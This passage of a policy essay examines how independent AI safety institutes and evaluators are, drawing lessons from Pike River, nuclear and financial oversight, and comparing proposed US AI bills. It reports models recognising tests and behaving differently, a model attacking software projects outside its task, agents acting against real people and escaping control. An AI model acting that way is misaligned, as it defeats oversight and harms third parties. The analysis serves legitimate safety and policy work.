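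Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an institute has softened a finding, and that only one such case in ten would be public by now. If the observer has heard of no such case, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. AISI's reports criticising named partners are much better evidence in its favour than the absence of known cases.

### Does an institute's involvement reassure anyone?

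Premise 3 is that people take an institute's involvement as a sign of safety. One objection is that the institutes offer no such assurance. The British government said in 2023 that AISI would not designate any system as safe, and most of what the institute publishes is worrying. In December, for example, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

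But most people don't read the institute's reports, and the version they get may be rosier. For example, CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, which covered AISI's first trends report, mentioned that every system remained vulnerable but also repeated the claim that "huge strides are being made". The safeguards had improved, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how good they are, which improvement since last year doesn't show.

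The institutes' involvement may also reassure officials. A minister asked about a dangerous model can truthfully answer that government experts have tested it. That answer is comforting even if the experts found serious problems and the company released the model anyway.

Premise 3 is plausible, but without a measurement it has less direct evidence behind it than premise 1. Researchers could run a simple experiment in which they tell people about a new model, mention to half of them that a government institute had tested it, and ask everyone how safe they think it is. The readers who follow AISI most closely seem the least likely to overrate it, since many of them are asking for a regulator.

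### What a clean report is worth

The harm from false assurance depends on how many dangerous models an evaluator misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a strict evaluator and a lenient one both clear 95% of the safe models. The strict evaluator also clears 30% of the dangerous models, and the lenient one clears 70%.

| Of 1,000 models | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
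|---|---|---|
| Safe models with a clean report | 855 | 855 |
| Dangerous models with a clean report | 30 | 70 |
| All clean reports | 885 | 925 |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous | 30 ÷ 885 = 3.4% | 70 ÷ 925 = 7.6% |

Someone who mistakes a lenient evaluator for a strict one will think the danger is less than half its true level. Suppose a hospital is willing to use a model if the chance of danger is below 5%. With no evaluator the chance is 10%, so the hospital refuses every model. With a strict evaluator it uses the models with clean reports, because their risk is below 5%. If the evaluator is lenient and the hospital doesn't know it, the hospital will accept a 7.6% risk that it would otherwise have refused.

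The hospital can't easily discover its mistake by counting clean reports. The strict evaluator clears 88.5% of models and the lenient one 92.5%, so each would clear about 18 out of 20. An observer who knew the strict evaluator's rate would need reports on roughly 450 models to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

Leniency might also make companies less careful. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that observe how good their evaluator is before deciding whether to spend time on safety. Companies that skip precautions finish sooner and are more likely to win the market. Under some conditions, a better chance of detection is enough to make companies switch from reckless to safe development. If a lenient evaluator instead let the share of dangerous models rise from 10% to 20%, the chance of danger after a clean report would be 15.6%, which is worse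 than the 10% that the hospital started with. However, the evaluators in *Both Eyes Open* can slow down a company they catch, and AISI cannot. Its tests would deter recklessness only if publicity hurt the company or a government acted on the results.

Even a lenient partner may be better than no partner, because a partner can learn things that no outsider could. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers have given the institutes deep access to their systems. Suppose an outsider who can test only the public version would miss 90% of the dangerous models. After a clean report from the outsider, the chance that a model is dangerous would be 9.5%, compared with 7.6% after a clean report from the lenient partner. So ending the partnership would leave the public with less information. The false assurance comes from treating that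 7.6% chance as if it were 3.4%.

The calculation doesn't depend on why an evaluator misses dangerous models, so the conclusion can be true even if premise 2 is false. An evaluator might miss them because it fears losing access, but also because the test is short, nobody thought to test for a new kind of danger, or the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. An institute with weak tests could therefore mislead the public just as badly as one that fears losing access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

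### The mine and the AI laboratory

The mine and the AI laboratory are alike in some ways that matter to the argument and different in others:

| | Pike River | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike** | | |
| Reliance on the firm's records | Inspectors depended on what the company sent | Testers depend on the company for the model and for what they know about it |
| Scarce expertise | Two inspectors for the whole country | About 100 staff at AISI, some of whom turned down far higher pay at AI companies |
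| Announced checks | The company knew when the inspector was coming | The developer hands over the model |
| Rare catastrophe | Years without an explosion proved little | Years without a catastrophe prove little |
| **Different** | | |
| Safety standard | Engineers knew at what concentration methane explodes | Experts have not agreed how much of a dangerous ability is too much |
| Reaction to the check | Methane is the same whether or not anyone measures it | A model may recognise a test and behave differently |
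| Few firms | Few mines, but inspectors could enter all of them | Few leading developers, and any of them can refuse |
| Pace of change | Inspectors heard of the underground fan three years before it was installed | AISI reported on three successive OpenAI models between spring and autumn 2026 |

The similarities to Pike River are closer in the private sector, where a company also chooses its outside testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on companies' own tests or testers they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement because AI institutes are neither part of the companies nor selected by them, although the institutes also need a company's invitation to test.

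Most of the differences make the AI tester's job harder. Poynter could have compared a gas reading with a known limit, and rules in other countries would have supported him about the fan. A tester who thinks a model is too dangerous has no such limit to cite. Rost contrasts AI testers with nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but can't prove that it lacks one. A company can therefore dispute a bad result more easily than Pike River Coal could have disputed a methane reading. Poynter held back partly because he feared losing in court, and a tester with a weaker standard has more reason to fear losing a dispute.

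Models that recognise tests create a problem that the mine inspectors never had. In an experiment that the AI Security Institute described in April, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute and one of its staff, despite the testers' initial precautions. Apollo Research, a private laboratory that tested Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rate of bad behaviour was not substantial evidence either way, according to Gooding. A clean result would have meant little even if the company had hidden nothing and the testers had been entirely independent of it.

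Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Astra often noticed that AISI's exercise might be a simulation, so it may have attacked the software projects because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI replied that other models have taken unauthorised action in real settings after wrongly deciding that those settings were simulated.

Testing an AI model can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people in July, and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. OpenAI published the system card for its model Astra on 3 September, during the pause. In AISI's published tests of Astra, other AI models simulated the internet so that the attacks could not reach anyone,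 but mistakes in the simulation helped Astra guess that it was in one.

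## Safeguards: how to keep access without dependence

Governments have tried most of the obvious remedies for overseers who lack independence, in many industries, but each remedy blocks only one kind of pressure. For example, a law that lets testers into a company's laboratory does not protect them from pressure by a minister who doesn't want to hear their findings.

### Access, publication and a duty to reply

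A legal right of access prevents a company from punishing a bad report by withholding its next model. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, and its allies told Senate leaders in September that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The EU AI Office has a right of access, at least to models on the market. The mine inspectors at Pike River had one too, but rarely demanded the records that would have alarmed them. A legal right may also make a company's engineers less willing to volunteer information that nobody has asked for.

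Access does little good without enough staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require the American centre to test every advanced model before release but would not let it block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule would bind companies only to the extent that the centre could finish its tests on time.

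A right to publish without the company's approval stops the company from making access conditional on silence. There is good evidence that publicity can change behaviour. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with large fines. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases just above and just below the size of fine that triggered a release. After a press release, other workplaces complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

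AI developers already attract far more publicity than a local factory, so another critical report might affect them less. Publishing reports can also help criminals. A sensible rule would give a company a fixed time to ask for dangerous technical details to be removed, but no say over the conclusion.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can't fine an airline or ground a plane, but it can still press for action. It has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, and the law requires the transportation secretary to reply to its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any of them. An AI institute could have a similar right to a public reply from developers, which would be a small burden for a company with a good answer. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain what it had changed, or why it had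 changed nothing, after the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside its task.

### Separate staff, ministries and money

OSHA also pays for free, confidential safety advice to small firms. The consultants work separately from its inspectors and issue no fines. The firm must fix any serious hazard the consultants find, and if it refuses, they refer the firm to the inspectors. A firm can ask for help without inviting a prosecution, and a consultant who is friendly with the manager isn't the one who decides whether to punish the firm. The drawback is that the inspectors learn nothing about most of the hazards the consultants see.

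AISI could have one team help companies repair their safeguards and another write its public assessments. With only about a hundred technical staff, it might struggle to find enough experts for both teams.

Moving an overseer out of a department that promotes the industry removes a different conflict. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress then abolished it and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The government broke up the Minerals Management Service for the same reason, but left leasing and safety under one superior.

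A neutral home for the American AI centre is harder to find. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it from Commerce to the Department of Energy, War or State. But Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and War wants to use their models. Moving the centre to either of those two departments might replace a conflict of interest over economic growth with one over procurement.

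Funding that firms can't withdraw protects an overseer from the pressure that made the US savings bank regulator court its fee-payers. The money can still come from industry. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the nuclear industry, but the law compels power companies to pay, and they can't switch to another regulator. The overseer still depends on the legislature, however. A draft American bill would have moved the AI centre out of the standards agency NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Transformer found that a House rule limited another bill to $20 million.

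### Rotation, job moves and outside seats

Rotation moves inspectors before they grow too close to a firm, but their replacements lack what they had learned about it. Limits on job moves between regulators and industry are meant to stop a firm from influencing an official with the prospect of a job. These limits could easily harm an AI institute, which needs people who have built advanced models. Makkai and Braithwaite's findings on nursing home inspectors suggest that the limits should apply more to people leaving for the industry than to people arriving from it.

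An institute could pay departing staff to wait before joining an AI company. If ten people a year left AISI for AI companies, and each earned £150,000 a year, six months' pay for all of them would cost £750,000, or roughly 1% of its budget. Some good candidates would still turn down a job with this restriction.

Giving outside parties a role in oversight makes it harder for an overseer and a firm to settle things quietly. After the Pike River mine disaster, New Zealand gave unions the right to appoint experienced representatives to inspect underground coal mines. An AI laboratory has no obvious equivalent of the miners, since most of the people at risk work elsewhere. One solution, in the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, is to involve state attorneys general, whom companies do not choose. They could ask to receive audits and incident reports, and could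 sue companies that broke the rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But each extra recipient could leak trade secrets, and attorneys general have their own political ambitions.

### Counting faults and testing the testers

An institute could publish how many serious faults it found in each model, how many the company fixed before release, and how many remained, instead of measuring companies' satisfaction. But staff might then look for easy faults to raise the count, and a falling count could mean either safer models or worse testing.

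Planting faults helps with the second problem. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' records could not have shown this failure rate, because nobody counts the weapons that screeners miss. An outside laboratory could build hidden flaws into several models and give them to an AI institute to test. If the institute found 14 of 20, it would probably miss around 30% of similar flaws in real models. The laboratory would need to keep inventing new flaws, and some real dangers might be harder to find than anything it could plant.

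### WorkSafe after Pike River

New Zealand is an example of how long such reforms can last. In 2013 it created WorkSafe, which the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) describes as a stand-alone regulatory agency, so the managers responsible for safety no longer had to divide their attention between it, immigration and accident compensation.

On 9 December 2019 the volcano Whakaari, or White Island, erupted with 47 tourists and guides on it, killing 22 of them. Scientists had raised the volcano's alert level three weeks earlier, but the tours continued. Tour operators needed a safety audit before WorkSafe would register them, and they hired the auditors themselves. In 2021 an independent review by the lawyer David Laurenson found that WorkSafe fell short of good practice in regulating visits to the island. Although WorkSafe was a single-purpose agency, it evidently still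 relied too heavily on other people's checks.

After the eruption, WorkSafe charged ten organisations and three individuals. Six of the organisations pleaded guilty, but judges dismissed the charges against six other defendants, and in February 2025 the High Court overturned the conviction of the last, the company that managed access to the island.

In June 2025 the workplace safety minister, Brooke van Velden, announced that WorkSafe would shift its priorities from enforcement to advice. She had toured the country to hear from businesses, and said many of them feared the regulator, got inconsistent answers from it and wasted money on precautions that did little for safety. She argued that firms don't ask for help from a regulator they fear. WorkSafe also opened a hotline for complaints about excessive use of road cones.

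Trade unions, the opposition Labour Party and relatives of men who died at Pike River objected. They argued that weaker enforcement would lead to more deaths in New Zealand, where the rate of workplace deaths is already higher than in Australia.

The minister was right that firms deserve consistent answers, and the failed Whakaari prosecutions suggest that WorkSafe itself was unsure whom the law covered. But WorkSafe could give clearer advice without issuing fewer notices. A sharp fall in notices, like the one at New Zealand's coal mines after 2005, would be an early sign that advice is replacing enforcement.

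The change of priorities also shows that ministers can still steer a regulator that is independent of a ministry. WorkSafe has its own board, but ministers appoint the board, set the budget and tell the agency what they expect. Fifteen years after Pike River, a minister could move the regulator back towards advice without abolishing it or taking away any of its powers.

### Inspectors who work inside the plant

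The NRC stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each American nuclear power plant, where they work full time. The power company must give them an office and immediate access, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Pike River's managers, by contrast, always had warning of an inspection. The NRC has long limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, to keep them from becoming too attached to it.

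Even so, resident inspectors missed one of the worst cases of damage at an American reactor. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 16 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the cooling water. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors had known of warning signs but not recognised their importance.

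The inspectors' superiors made a more troubling decision. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner expense, which the NRC's chairman disputed. The agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, rotated its inspectors and collected compulsory fees. These safeguards did not stop senior officials from worrying about the company's costs, although the inspector general's outside audit did reveal that worry.

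Working inside a firm can also make an overseer friendlier to it. After the financial crisis, David Beim, a business professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside large banks. One employee told him they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Resident inspectors at an AI company could watch training, internal tests and staff's use of unreleased models. They might have noticed the escapes of summer 2026 much sooner than a tester who receives a finished model. A seven-year posting would probably be too long, since the industry has changed drastically in less time. But inspectors who moved every year or two would arrive at each company knowing a rival's secrets, so the companies would want strict confidentiality rules.

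### Three bills and Anthropic's draft

Three bills before the US Congress would put some of these safeguards into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing and how easily the government can act.

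The July version of FRONTIER, the least prescriptive of the three bills, would make the largest developers hire a licensed private verifier. The requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

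The secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. An official in Poynter's position could therefore suspend a model before having to defend the decision. A company that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so one such fine might not be enough to make it comply. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime.

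Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers but would require government approval before each release, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove an emergency to keep a model off the market.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Of the bills, it is the closest to the NRC's arrangement. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let the American centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew.

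Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

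FRONTIER uses similar figures, but its verifiers need a licence, while Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register. Anthropic's draft also differs in requiring the government to show a court that the risk was imminent before blocking the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. The company later promised to rewrite a clause overriding some state laws.

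| Proposal | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July version) | The developer hires a licensed verifier | The developer must publish a redacted yearly compliance audit | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers do the testing; no payment rule reported | No rule reported | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
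| SAFE AI | The government uses its own evaluators | Companies must disclose more; no rule reported for evaluators | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | The company may pay a registered evaluator | No rule reported | The government, after persuading a court |

The right to publish seems to have received the least attention, although it matters most when a test ends in disagreement. Even under FRONTIER, the public would see a yearly audit of whether a company followed its own safety framework and the rules, but the verifier's continuing assessment of whether the company's precautions are good enough would be harder to obtain. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, notes that the July bill exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests.

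None of the bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the July version of FRONTIER has been in committee since 23 July. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Targeted News Service. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new one. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

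### Licensed private auditors

Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the theory behind private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and lose their licences if they let companies fall below the required level.

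Competition among verifiers could produce better tests than a government office on a fixed budget. But the verifiers' customers would be the firms they inspect, as was the case for the certifiers in the Grenfell case. They would also have few customers, because there are only about five leading developers. A verifier with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. The Gujarat trial suggests a remedy in which the regulator assigns verifiers by lottery and pays them from a common fund. None of these proposals is reported to include it.

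Paying verifiers for each dangerous model they catch may not work either. Bova and colleagues, whose model of AI evaluators was described earlier, found that such bounties can fail because a good verifier deters recklessness and then has few dangerous models left to catch. They favour paying verifiers for showing that they can detect danger, which could be tested by planting faults for them to find.

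Financial auditing has the longest record of this arrangement. American companies choose and pay their auditors. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years, and created a board to inspect the auditors' work. In 2023 that board found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it examined. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without the inspections, investors would have had no figure. FRONTIER has a milder version of this check, a yearly GAO report on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

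*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that FRONTIER's oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Auditors also need a standard to measure against. Accountants have agreed rules on what counts as revenue, but for AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

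Private auditing is nevertheless starting before legislation is in place. A White House group called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. Companies have less than a month to do so, and the auditor they can hire fastest may be one they already know.

### The case against stronger powers

If the institutes had stronger powers, companies might give them only the minimum that the law required, which could make their tests less useful. Leaving enforcement to a separate body would reduce this problem, and so would penalizing companies much more heavily for concealing a fault than for reporting one. A regulator with strong powers can still get information, since the NRC's inspectors have unrestricted access to companies that they can shut down. But those companies sell electricity, and have fewer secrets to protect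 from competitors than AI companies do.

Delay also does harm. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help hospitals repair them, but while it waits for approval, criminals might find the flaws first. Licensing every release, as MONITOR would, delays safe models along with dangerous ones. An emergency power delays only the models that worry someone, but it fails if nobody notices the danger in time.

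A government could also use the power to stop a release against companies it dislikes, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes this fear plausible. However, the administration is already stopping models without such a law. ARI's August framework described it as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". FRONTIER would restrain the government as well as the companies. Orders on these grounds would need written reasons, would expire, and would have to survive a hearing, and no other federal official could use the same grounds to restrict a model by another route. A clear legal power with these limits would probably be harder to abuse than the present arrangement. MONITOR's approval power could be more open to abuse if its criteria were vague, because an official could block a company by not deciding.

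The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve through legislation. If the SAFE AI Act put ten evaluators in each of five companies, and each evaluator cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $15 million a year, equal to the American centre's entire funding for 2026. Private verifiers would face the same shortage because they would hire from the same small group of people, and they could outbid the government. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

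Recruiting that team would take time, which may be one reason most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. In the 18 months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went from selling coding assistants to investigating how their agents had broken into other organisations. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but for the first 18 months the officials using it would have to rely largely on the evaluators they already have.
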